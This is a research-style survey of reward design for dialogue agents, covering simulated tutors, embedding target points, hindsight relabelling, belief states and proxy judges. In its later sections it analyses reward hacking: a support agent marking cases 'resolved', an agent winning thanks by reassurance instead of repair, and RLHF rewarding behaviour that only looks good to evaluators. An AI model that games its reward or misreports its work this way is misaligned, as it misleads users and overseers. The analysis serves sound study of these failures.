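The 91% is harder to interpret because the researchers generated the chess explanations with a language model and took the correct moves from a chess engine, so they had no record of how the real players would have responded. A simulator that nearly always takes advice may be easier to teach than a person.

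Competitive players then rated the explanations of three tutors.

| Training | No misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 |

The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 made more factual errors than the untrained one. This is possible because Stockfish evaluates only the student's new move, so the tutor earns full reward even if the student finds the right move after a false explanation. The StudentSim reward also penalised explanations that misdescribed the board and had a component for teaching style, so its tutor's better accuracy isn't necessarily due to a more realistic student. The ratings also don't show whether anyone who read the explanations would play better.

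### Mathematics tutoring without a pupil

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes mathematics tutoring among its tests. The paper is mainly about how to divide credit for the outcome between turns.

1. A language model plays the user. It has the complete text of a maths problem, but its instructions tell it to be vague at first and let the tutor ask for details.
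2. The conversation lasts at most five turns. Another language model then compares the tutor's answer with an answer key and gives an outcome R of 1 or 0.
3. A separate network learns from these outcomes which turns tend to lead to success. Its score sₖ for turn k is the sum, over the words in the turn, of β log(π/p), where π is the probability the network gives a word, p is the probability a fixed reference model gives it, and β is a constant.
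4. In the normalised version, turn k receives the share R × exp(sₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/η). The setting η controls how evenly the credit is spread.

If three turns score 2, 1 and 0 and η is 1, they receive rewards of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The shares always add up to the outcome, so dividing the credit doesn't change the total reward for a conversation. The tutor also receives a small penalty for each token it writes.

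The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter tutor trained with one of the paper's three learning methods.

| How the tutor was rewarded | Correct answers | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8% | 1,700 |
| Full outcome credited to every turn | 29.1% | 1,440 |
| Outcome split at random between turns | 30.0% | 1,180 |
| Outcome split by the learned scores | 32.5% | 620 |

The tutor became more accurate and much briefer. Its accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than with a random split, and with another learning method, the learned scores improved accuracy by just 0.3 points over training on the outcome alone. Three human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The learned scores matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance.

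The experiment replaces the human pupil with a simulated user, which isn't really a pupil because it has the whole problem from the start and nobody checks whether it can solve anything afterwards. The information that matters for the reward passes from the user to the tutor, which has to find out what the problem is and answer it. A tutor that writes out the solution earns full reward even if a real pupil would learn nothing from it. This reward is reasonable for getting a user's problem solved. To reward teaching, a designer could keep the same method of dividing credit and replace R with a pupil's score on a later test.

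### What each reward needs

| Goal | What the reward function needs |
|---|---|
| Novelty | The transcript |
| News | The transcript and an estimate of what the user knew beforehand |
| Belief | Estimates of the user's beliefs before and after |
| Knowledge | Those estimates, an answer key and a test of understanding |

Only novelty passes the exact test for every user, provided the embedding preserves enough of the conversation. An agent can sometimes bring the missing information into the transcript by asking for it. For example, if a pupil solves an unseen equation in the chat, a program can check the answer from the text. The designer should choose the questions, because an agent that writes its own quiz can maximize its reward by making the quiz easy. Even then, a correct answer may not show that the pupil has learned, since the pupil might have used a calculator or asked a friend.

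Asking the user doesn't help verify facts about the world. A train's platform can change from day to day, so the agent's answer has to be checked against the railway's own data. Maths problems and chess positions suit test-based rewards because they contain everything needed to work out the answer. Whether a landlord may keep a deposit, however, depends on the lease, the local law and any damage to the property.

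## Goals as target points in semantic space

The rewards described so far measure quantities such as sentiment, number of turns or bits of information. A designer can instead embed an example of the outcome they want and use that embedding as a target point, rewarding the agent for bringing the conversation close to it. This lets anyone set a goal by writing a sentence, without labelling data or training a classifier.

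### Points, directions, regions and functions

Let v be the embedding of a reply or a conversation. A designer can turn its position into a reward in four ways.

- For a point goal, the designer picks a target t, and the reward is minus the distance from v to t.
- For a direction goal, the designer picks a vector w, and the reward is w · v. The agent earns more the further it goes in that direction.
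- For a region goal, the designer picks a set of points, and the reward is 1 inside the set and 0 outside.
- For a function goal, the designer supplies any rule r(v), such as a trained network. The other three are special cases.

Suppose a company wants its agent to answer complaints with either an apology or an explanation, but not both, because an explanation added to an apology can sound like an excuse. Let each reply be embedded in two dimensions, where x is 1 if the reply apologises and y is 1 if it explains.

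| Reply | (x, y) | Point: target (1, 0) | Direction: x + y | Region: 0.5 < x + y < 1.5 | Function: 3x + 2y − 6xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology only | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Explanation only | (0, 1) | −1.41 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Only the region and the function rank both acceptable replies above both unacceptable ones. No target point can do this. For a target at (a, b), the squared distances to "neither" and "both" add up to a² + b² + (1 − a)² + (1 − b)², and the squared distances to the two acceptable replies have the same total. If both acceptable replies were closer to the target than both unacceptable ones, their total would be smaller. Directions fail for a similar reason, since the scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂. The function can also rank the apology above the explanation, which a region can't do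 because it has only two grades.

The proof relies on the four replies forming a rectangle. If the embedding had a third coordinate that was 1 only when a reply did both things, the direction (1, 1, −2) would score the replies 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. So the goals a direction can express depend on which features the encoder has computed.

Some goals can be expressed as a direction but not as a target point. Suppose the agent should apologise as strongly as possible, with any amount of explanation. Replies at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) should get the same reward, and the direction (1, 0) gives each of them 1. No point is equally far from three points on a line, so any target point rewards some amounts of explanation more than others. This difference disappears if all embeddings have length 1, as they do in most search systems. The squared distance from v to t is then 2 − 2(t · v), so the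 points closest to t are also the furthest in the direction of t.

In high dimensions, point goals also have a more practical problem, because irrelevant variation can hide the effect of success. SCOPE's embedding has 4,096 coordinates, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose success moves one coordinate by 2, which changes the squared distance to the target by 4, while the others vary independently for reasons unrelated to the goal. Even if the target is average on those other coordinates, they contribute about 4,095 to the squared distance, give or take 90. The distance is therefore almost useless for detecting success, whereas a reward based on a direction could measure only the coordinate that matters. Real coordinates are correlated, so the exact figures would differ.

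### Relabelling failures as successes

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to pursue many goals. Its policy takes the state and a goal g as input, and the reward function r(s, a, g) also depends on the goal. A typical reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and 0 when it does. An untrained agent may never reach a difficult goal, in which case every reward is −1 and the agent has nothing to learn from.

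*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a way for an agent to learn from episodes that miss their goal. If a robot arm tries to push a block to (3, 4) but leaves it at (1, 2), the program stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with (1, 2) as the goal, so the second copy counts as a success. As *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) describes it, the substitute goal can be any state the agent reached later in the episode. The substitute goals automatically get harder as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches states that a random one would not. In the 2017 experiments, the method worked better with success-or-failure rewards than with rewards that gave partial credit. This is a reason to be wary of using distance to a target as the reward, although those experiments did not involve conversation.

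Relabelling requires a function m that computes the achieved goal from the state. *Advances in Experience Replay* (2018) writes this goal as m(s_t), where s_t is the final state. For the robot, m returns the block's position. For a target point in semantic space, m is the embedding function, so the point where the conversation ended becomes the new target. Relabelling can therefore teach an agent to reach points, but it can't show whether a point represents what the user wanted.

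### Why film bookings needed a different method

Lu, Zhang and Chen (2018) found in *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures* that the plain method can't be used for booking film tickets, because a booking agent has to discover the user's goal by talking, whereas the robot is told where the block should go.

Changing the goal afterwards would also make the recorded dialogue inconsistent. If a user asks for Wednesday and the agent books Tuesday, relabelling the goal as Tuesday produces an episode in which someone who wants Tuesday asks for Wednesday. An agent trained on many such episodes would learn to ignore what users ask for. This problem doesn't arise when a robot moves a block, because the block's motion doesn't depend on the robot's goal in the way a user's replies depend on the user's goal.

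Lu and colleagues keep the user's goal and give the agent credit for completing parts of it. They represent a goal as a set of constraints, such as an action film starring Jackie Chan, and requests, such as the film's title and start time. Any non-empty subset of these items is a subgoal. A goal with ten items has over a thousand subgoals, so the program checks only whether each turn has added an item to those already established.

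In one failed conversation, the agent establishes the film, city and time by the user's fifth message, but asks which film six more times after that. The researchers had two ways to use this conversation.

- **Trimming** cuts the conversation off once the agent has achieved a subgoal and stores what is left as a success. The bonus is one point per item established, far below the 80 points for a real booking, so that the agent doesn't settle for subgoals.
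- **Stitching** joins the useful opening to the end of a successful conversation that had established the same three facts. The result is an artificial conversation that goes on to settle the date, the cinema and the number of tickets.

Stitching works only if the agent's state is similar on both sides of the join. A limit of 0.2 to 0.5 on the KL divergence between the two states gave the best results. A limit of 2 allowed joins between conversations that didn't fit together, and the agent never learned a good policy.

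Both methods helped agents learn faster with simulated users. In a harder test, the researchers removed the initial training on example conversations and cut the agent's memory from 100,000 stored samples to 1,000. Agents with standard replay then completed no bookings, while the new methods brought the success rate above 50%. In a comparison under normal conditions, all the agents ended up about equally good, so the gain was mainly in speed.

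The simulator, which had access to the user's goal, supplied the check for subgoals. With real users, a program could look for constraints stated in the conversation but would miss any that users never mention.

In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) keep the goal fixed and change what the agent said. A language model reviews a finished conversation and suggests what the agent should have said at some earlier point. A second model, fine-tuned on real conversations, writes how the rest might have gone, and a third scores the result. Agents trained on these rewritten conversations outperformed earlier agents in conversations with real people, both in mental health support and in asking for charitable donations. The method doesn't need to identify an achieved goal from the state, but it depends on the simulated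 replies and the scores being accurate. Hong and colleagues found that language models without fine-tuning simulated overly agreeable people.

### Steering towards a topic

Some agents have a target in the ordinary sense of a topic. Yang, Li and Guo (2021), in *Multi-Turn Target-Guided Topic Prediction with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give their agent a word such as "job", which the user can't see, and the agent has to bring the chat round to it. This resembles the semantic-similarity reward in the emotion experiments, except that the target there was the user's latest message and so kept moving. The reward for each turn is a weighted sum of three terms:

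R = αR_ta + βR_ls + γR_ts

Here R_ta indicates whether the current topic is similar enough to the target to count as reaching it, R_ls measures how closely successive topics are related, and R_ts is the gain in similarity to the target since the previous topic. The weights are α, β and γ, so γ isn't a discount factor.

As with SCOPE's rewards, only the first and last topics affect the undiscounted total of R_ts, so a sudden jump earns as much from this term as a gradual approach. The relatedness term favours a smooth route. The agent also discards candidate topics that are less similar to the target than earlier ones, which rules out detours even when a detour would be the natural way to reach the target.

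In simulated English conversations, the agent reached its target 91.2% of the time, in 4.8 turns on average. The best earlier system reached it 89.0% of the time, and a chatbot with no steering 7.2%. To count as reaching the target, the agent only has to choose a topic close enough to it. In an example from an earlier system, a user talking about country music mentions not being much of a singer, and the agent replies that it had to get a job as a child to help its parents. This counts as reaching the target "job", although the user gave no sign of wanting to talk about work.

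### Negation and numbers

Topics work well as target points because embedding models are good at placing texts on the same subject close together. These models are much worse at separating a statement from its denial.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of the nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. If the headline were the target point, an agent would get a higher reward for contradicting it than for restating it.

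Cao repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The models put the negation closer about 23% of the time for the highest-rated pairs and 52% of the time for pairs rated roughly similar.

More recent measurements show the same problem. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that adds the words "very well" and 0.98 with its negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that match text with sound, on a scale where 0 means that the opposite statement is no closer to the original than an unrelated one and 1 means that it is as close as a true paraphrase. Five versions of one model averaged 1.07, and another model averaged 1.05.

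Embeddings can also miss differences between numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggle to capture numerical details, such as whether a market share grew by 2% or 20%. An agent rewarded for offering customers something close to "a 2% discount" might lose very little reward by offering 20%.

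Most of these tests use single sentences. Embeddings of a whole conversation history may well be less sensitive to one "not", because it is a smaller part of the text, but these studies didn't measure that.

### How many sets a single vector can pick out

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, examine a limit that would apply even to an ideal encoder. A search system stores n documents as vectors of length 1, turns each query into another such vector u, scores document v by u · v, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is a query that returns it, with each document in the set beating each one outside by at least 2γ. The number of such sets, C(n, k), then has to satisfy

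C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where d is the number of dimensions and γ is now a margin. The proof has three steps.

1. Take two different sets. Each contains a document that the other lacks, so their queries have to rank that pair of documents in opposite orders, each by at least 2γ.
2. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap.
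3. All these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of a small one, so there can't be more of them than that.

With γ = 0.1, a system that can return any 100 of a million documents needs at least 425 dimensions, and one that can return any 1,000 needs at least 3,296.

Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short texts about what invented people like. Each query is a question about who likes a given thing, and two texts answer it. The best embedding model ranked only 19% of the correct texts in its top 100. In a small version with 46 texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the texts instead of comparing vectors and answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

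A lack of dimensions doesn't explain those failures. The researchers found that 12 dimensions are enough for the small version if a program adjusts the vectors directly, and some of the models that failed had 4,096. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for margins of the best possible order. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, n, so they see no need for high dimensions in large searches.

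Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, attribute the difficulty to training. They fixed the document vectors for 20 datasets and used the correct answers to compute a good vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. Trained encoders, which are given only the query's words, rarely retrieved more than half. On the LIMIT dataset, one encoder learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved 6.8% of the right documents for new queries.

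### From search to goals

The theorem applies to goals if conversations take the place of documents and a direction goal (or a point goal, since the vectors have length 1) takes the place of the query. The relevant documents become the conversations that the goal counts as good. A goal might accept half of all conversations, so k is much larger than in a search. With 4,096 dimensions and γ = 0.1, for any embedding of more than about 14,200 conversations, some goals that accept half of them can't be expressed as directions.

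The theorem concerns an embedding that must work for every possible set, and nearly all of those sets are arbitrary lists that no designer would want. If the designer has only one goal and can choose the embedding, one dimension is enough, with good conversations at 1 and bad ones at −1. Weller and colleagues also say they can't tell in advance which kinds of set a model will fail on. So the theorem doesn't show that "leave the user informed", or any other particular goal, is inexpressible.

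The training problem carries over more directly. A designer with enough labelled conversations may well find a direction that suits one goal. It is harder to build an agent that turns a new goal stated in words, such as "apologise without admitting fault", into the right vector. That task is the same as encoding a new query, and it is what made target points attractive.

### Learned functions over the same space

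Defenders of embedding rewards can reply that most of these faults come from scoring by distance or dot product. A trained function can handle "either but not both" and ignore irrelevant coordinates. Weller and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to such a function, because it can accept any set of conversations as long as no conversation in the set shares a point with one outside it.

Some evidence suggests that semantic space can represent negation too. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text embeddings of models that match text with images. Adding "not" shifted the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts (the average cosine between shifts was 0.62). The embeddings contained information about negation, but the similarity score used it poorly.

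Cao left the embedding models unchanged and weighted each coordinate by how well it separated paraphrases from negations. On a test with three candidate paraphrases, where guessing scores 33%, 200 training examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%. Using 1,000 examples raised it only to 75%, though one weight per coordinate is a very simple function. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrained the encoder with synthetic examples, which improved results on negation while roughly preserving general performance.

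A learned function is still sensitive to small errors in a planner's predictions, because two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are only 0.2 apart. The designer also needs labelled examples for each goal, whereas a target point needs only one sentence. Hindsight relabelling becomes less reliable too, because the program must use the learned functions to decide which goals a conversation achieved, and their mistakes become false successes in the training data.

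Training may also fail to find a function that exists. "Either but not both" is the simplest case of parity, which is whether an odd number of conditions hold. Wikum and colleagues built a search task out of hidden parities that a small network can solve perfectly. They prove that any method that learns only from averages over the training data, as gradient descent does under certain conditions, needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance. This is a worst case, since few designers would want a goal that depends on whether an odd number of fifty conditions hold.

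And no function of the embedding can distinguish a true "I've cancelled the payment" from a false one, since the text is the same.

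## Goals that depend on the situation

Two conversations can match word for word even though the customer gets what she wants in only one of them. For example, a bank's chat agent writes "I've cancelled the payment", and the customer answers "Great, thanks." The payment may have been stopped, or the agent may have had no access to the payment system, in which case the money leaves the account that night.

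### The same-text argument

Four premises lead to the conclusion that no reward function on the text can equal such a goal.

1. The goal takes different values in two cases. Here the payment stops in one and goes through in the other.
2. The two cases have the same dialogue history.
3. Any representation of the dialogue history depends on the history alone, so it is the same in both cases.
4. A reward function on that representation has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same number.

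This argument applies the exact test for embeddings to the transcript itself. Its last two premises are true of functions in general, so anyone who rejects the conclusion for a particular goal has to show either that the two cases are equally good or that they would leave different records.

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, giving both cases the same reward c is off by 1 − c in the successful case and by c in the failed one, so the error is at least 0.5 in one of them. Giving the reward turn by turn doesn't lower this bound, because the histories match at every turn, so the rewards and the returns under any discount factor match too.

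Many ordinary goals have pairs of cases like this.

| Goal | User's last message | Goal met | Goal not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed | "Done, thanks." | The boiler is heating water | The boiler is cold and the user hasn't checked |
| Claim true | "Good to know." | The pharmacy does open on Sundays | The pharmacy closed for good last month |
| Advice understood | "Makes sense." | The user can apply the advice to her own lease | She is too embarrassed to ask again |
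| Consent freely given | "Yes, go ahead." | The user wants to share his medical records | A relative is telling him what to type |
| Relief that lasts | "I feel much better." | She still feels better next week | The panic returns that night |

Depending on the goal, the missing fact needed to compute the reward may concern the state of a machine, the wider world, the user's mind, the relationship between two people, or the future. For example, nobody can know when the chat ends whether the user's relief will last, so a reward for lasting relief can only be computed later.

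The argument applies to single conversations. A designer who only wants to know which of two agents is better may not need the right score for each conversation, as long as the average scores are right.

### Conditions for a speech act

The philosopher J. L. Austin studied utterances that perform an action instead of describing one, such as "I promise" or "I bet you a pound". In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) he listed the conditions they need to succeed. There must be an accepted procedure, and the right people must carry it out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. Where the procedure calls for certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them and act accordingly afterwards.

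If the procedure, people or circumstances are wrong, the act doesn't take place, which is called a misfire. For example, a couple are not married if the person conducting the ceremony had no authority to do so. Insincerity is called an abuse, and the act still takes place. Someone who promises to pay without intending to has still made a promise.

A designer can check some of these conditions for "Yes, go ahead" from a transcript, such as whether the agent explained what it was asking for and whether the user agreed to all of it. The transcript doesn't show whether the person typing owns the account, whether he means what he writes, or what he will do tomorrow. The designer also has to decide which defects make consent void and which only make it regrettable, since void consent should presumably receive no reward.

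An institution can adopt a rule that certain words are enough to give consent. If a bank decides that typing CONFIRM in a logged-in session authorises a transfer, a program can check the log for that authorisation. But the bank has then replaced free consent with a narrower goal, recorded authorisation, which a customer who types CONFIRM under pressure still meets.

Austin also distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning, from what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as alarming or convincing someone. A clear warning in the right circumstances counts as a warning by convention, even if the listener ignores it. Relief and understanding are effects on the listener, and no convention guarantees them.

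### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* makes a related claim about human values in general. It argues that people care mostly about latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. They care about the actual state of those things, not their own estimate of it. The user with the boiler wants hot water, not just the belief that the boiler works.

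Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but they miss killings that the pictures don't show. The system may then learn that people prefer killings to stay out of the news. Ratings of a chat transcript carry the same risk, because they reflect only the failures that the raters notice.

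Better information would help with the problems described so far. A harder problem is that the thing a person cares about may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Similarly, a user might ask an agent to remove the virus that is slowing down her laptop, when the laptop has no virus and the disk is full. A program with access to every file could find all the facts and still not determine whether the agent had done what she asked. The designer might count a faster laptop, an accurate explanation, or both as success.

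The essay takes its title from this problem of working out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model of it. Wentworth calls it the main conceptual barrier to AI alignment, which is a much stronger claim than the laptop example can support. A commenter on the essay proposes that the answer should depend on how people would want their own concepts revised, since people often discover that something they valued isn't real. In the laptop example, the agent could explain about the disk and ask whether clearing it would be enough, which works when the user can follow the explanation.

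### A better encoder

The third premise holds for every encoder, so a better encoder can't change the conclusion, but it can show that some supposed examples aren't examples. If the user mentioned a red warning light six turns before writing "Done, thanks", and the manual says a red light means the boiler has locked out, the text contains evidence that the fault remains. A weak model might miss the connection and treat the conversation like any other that ends in thanks. In long chats, identical full transcripts are much rarer than identical last messages.

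Sound and video can also help, but they do so by adding observations. A long pause before "yes", which a text transcript leaves out, may be a sign of pressure. Two callers under different amounts of pressure can still sound the same, just as people who feel differently can express the same sentiment.

### Adding the state of the world

A designer can also tell the two cases apart by recording more than the words. *I love your chain mail!* (Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this in LIGHT, a multiplayer text game set in a medieval fantasy world. Characters can talk, handle objects, hug or hit each other, and use 22 expressive gestures such as nodding. The game engine tracks every location, object and character, so it can detect when a character has acted.

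The agent plays one character and may only speak. Its task is to get another character to take a specific action, such as picking up a weapon. It earns +1 if the other character takes exactly that action within the time limit and 0 otherwise. In one successful episode, the agent, playing a guard, told an archer "This is the armory! The king keeps the best weapons here", and the archer took a weapon.

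The table shows how often agents succeeded within three turns.

| Agent | Game actions, familiar settings | Game actions, new settings | Gestures, familiar settings | Gestures, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random remarks | 34.9% | 34.4% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Imitates human players, given the goal | 41.4% | 41.0% | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| Trained to choose among likely remarks | 53.7% | 44.9% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
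| Trained to choose a topic | 56.1% | 49.6% | 48.2% | 42.7% |

When the goal was a game action, random remarks succeeded about a third of the time, probably because each goal came from something the partner's character had done in an earlier game between people. Reinforcement learning still improved the results in every column. The partner was always a fixed model that imitated human players, so the results don't show how well the agents would persuade a person.

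The goal can be written as a reward function because the engine records what characters do. Two episodes with identical dialogue get different rewards if the archer takes the weapon in only one of them. But the engine records only actions. In another episode, an agent playing a songbird told a wasp to get out, the wasp hit it, and the agent got its reward because its goal was to be hit. Similarly, a reward for making a character smile wouldn't show whether the character was amused. This doesn't matter in LIGHT, where the simulated characters have no amusement to measure, but it would matter with a person, who could click "agree" without agreeing.

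Outside games, the nearest equivalents are booking databases, bank ledgers and sensors. If the record includes the ledger entry, a reward function can distinguish a stopped payment from one that went through. The function must read the ledger directly, because the agent's report of it is text that may not match the ledger.

Records and sensors can also miss things. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. A support agent with permission to edit its company's records could mark every case "resolved". The same-text argument then applies to the enlarged record, because a case the agent resolved looks the same there as one it only marked as resolved.

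The parties may also have access to different facts. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) formally models a person and an AI assistant who each receive their own observations of a shared world. In the boiler chat, the user can look at the boiler and the agent may have the manufacturer's error logs. A reward function that uses only one of these sources can miss a failure that the other would reveal.

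### Keeping a belief about hidden facts

When nobody can observe the situation directly, a program can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each thing that might be true, as some dialogue systems do for what the user wants. A belief-based reward is the average reward over the possible situations:

r(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of situation s and r(s, a) is the reward for action a in that situation.

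As an invented example, a user has no internet connection. In 60% of such cases the cause is a loose cable, and in the rest it is an outage at the provider. The agent asks the user to push the cable in, which works if the cable was the cause. Users say thanks 90% of the time when this works and 30% of the time when it doesn't, because some are polite before they have checked. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the connection works after a "thanks" is

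0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82

The agent earns 0.82 when a user says thanks, whether the user's connection works or is still down. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* makes the general point that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. Belief states are an orderly way to use the evidence in the text, but they can't distinguish between situations that produce the same text.

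However, they can give the agent a reason to gather more evidence. The same paper suggests giving a reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. If the threshold is a probability of 0.95, the agent receives no reward after "thanks", when the probability is 0.82. It can then ask whether the light on the router is green. If 98% of users with a working connection say yes, and 5% of users without one do, a yes raises the probability to 0.99 and the agent receives the reward.

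A reward equal to the probability itself would not encourage the agent to ask the question. Averaged over the possible answers, the probability is the same after a question as before it, so the agent gains nothing by asking unless the answer helps it fix the fault. With a reward based on the threshold, however, the agent may prefer to coax a clear yes out of the user.

The accuracy of a belief also depends on the model that produces it. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, trace how errors in a learned model of the hidden state affect a reward learned from people's comparisons. These errors distort the beliefs, which in turn distort the description of each conversation and the reward learned from it. Collecting more comparisons reduces the error that comes from sampling but not the error that comes from the model.

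They prove that belief errors stay bounded over time if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Both κ terms run from 0 to 1. κ_P is high if the next hidden state depends little on the current one, and κ_Φ is high if different hidden states produce similar observations. The condition suits situations that change often, because old mistakes then stop mattering. Many facts behind a conversation don't change often. During the conversation, a broken boiler stays broken and a working one stays working, so κ_P is zero. The left side is then at least 1 whatever the value of κ_Φ, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so beliefs about a boiler may still be accurate, though showing that would require another argument.

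### Rewarding the expected goal

As with user sentiment, the most promising reply is that a reward function only has to be right on average. A support service with two agents, each handling 100 faults, shows when this reply works.

- Agent A fixes 80 faults. It gets thanks from 75 users, all of whom have a working device. Of the 25 who leave without a word, 5 have a working device.
- Agent B mostly reassures people. It fixes 40 faults and gets thanks from 90 users, including all 40 with a working device.

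The company checks what happened after Agent A's conversations and uses the results to fit a judge, a program that scores each conversation by its ending. A conversation that ends in thanks scores 1, because every user who thanked Agent A had a working device. One that ends in silence scores 0.2, because 5 of the 25 silent users did. Agent A's average reward is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80, which equals its success rate. Agent B's is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.92, more than twice its success rate.

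The company can refit the judge on what happened to B's users. The judge then scores thanks at 40/90 = 0.44 and silence at 0, and B's average falls to the correct 0.40. But someone has to check B's faults to get those numbers, and refitting doesn't fix the comparison.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Judge fitted to A's outcomes | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Judge fitted to B's outcomes | 0.33 | 0.40 |
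| Judge fitted to both | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Every judge ranks B above A. B gets more thanks, so any judge that scores only the ending and rates thanks above silence will rank B higher. Each judge is accurate on average for the data used to build it, but a company that trained one agent on any of them would push that agent towards reassurance.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The support judge is hackable, since moving from A to B raises the proxy and halves the true success rate. The paper also proves that if every randomised policy is available, any proxy can be hacked unless it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A hackable proxy may still work in practice, because training may never reach the policies that exploit it.

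#### Using the whole record

The judge's main defect is that it ignores most of the conversation. A's transcripts contain repair steps and B's contain reassurance, and a judge that read them could learn that thanks means less after reassurance. The argument for expected-goal rewards is much stronger for such a judge. By Bayes' rule, the probability of situation z given a full history h is proportional to

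P(z) × ∏ P(user's reply | z, history so far) × ∏ π(agent's message | history so far)

where π is the agent's policy. The agent chooses its messages from the history alone, so the last product is the same for every z and cancels. The probability of z given h therefore doesn't depend on which agent produced the history. The same holds if the agent's actions change the situation, as long as the history records them. A reward equal to the expected goal given the full history then gives every agent its true average, including agents that nobody has built yet.

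*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) states that some reward function on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that this function often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is too hard to use in practice. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes an extreme version. If a fixed procedure reliably does the job, the designer can reward the agent only for following it, but programming the procedure directly would usually be easier.

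So a reward on text can still rank agents correctly despite the same-text argument, but it needs three things that the support company may not have.

It needs a correct probability for every kind of conversation that an agent might produce. A's transcripts include few conversations in which an agent only reassures people, so a judge fitted to those transcripts can only give such conversations a score that is a guess. Better general knowledge, such as the fact that reassurance doesn't repair a boiler, might improve the guess.

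This approach works only if users keep behaving the same way. If people learn that the agent gives up when thanked, some will stop thanking it, and the old probabilities will no longer apply.

Finally, the record has to include everything the agent knew and did. Suppose the repair tool returns an error message that the agent reads but the judge never receives. The agent's choice of words is then evidence about the fault, because a message like "All sorted" may be more or less likely after an error. The policy no longer cancels, so the meaning of "All sorted" can change as training changes the policy.

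#### How many faults to check

Checking ten randomly chosen faults can be enough to expose an agent like B. B fixes 40% of faults, so on average it would have fixed four of the ten. If the judge's figure of 0.92 were right, the chance of four or fewer being fixed would be about 1 in 24,000. Checking 100 faults would estimate B's success rate to within about 10 percentage points.

The sample has to come from the current agent, though. Training changes the agent continually, so a company that checked only at the start would have the same problem as the judge fitted to A. Rare failures are also hard to catch by sampling. Ten checks would probably miss dangerous advice given to one user in a thousand.

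### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Companies often train agents on people's preferences between outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people giving feedback can be in the same position as the support judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards if evaluators see only part of what the agent did.

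In one model of RLHF, an evaluator receives an observation o, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers outputs with a higher expected return under that belief. RLHF then optimises J_obs, which measures how good the agent's behaviour looks to the evaluator, instead of the true expected return J that the designer wanted.

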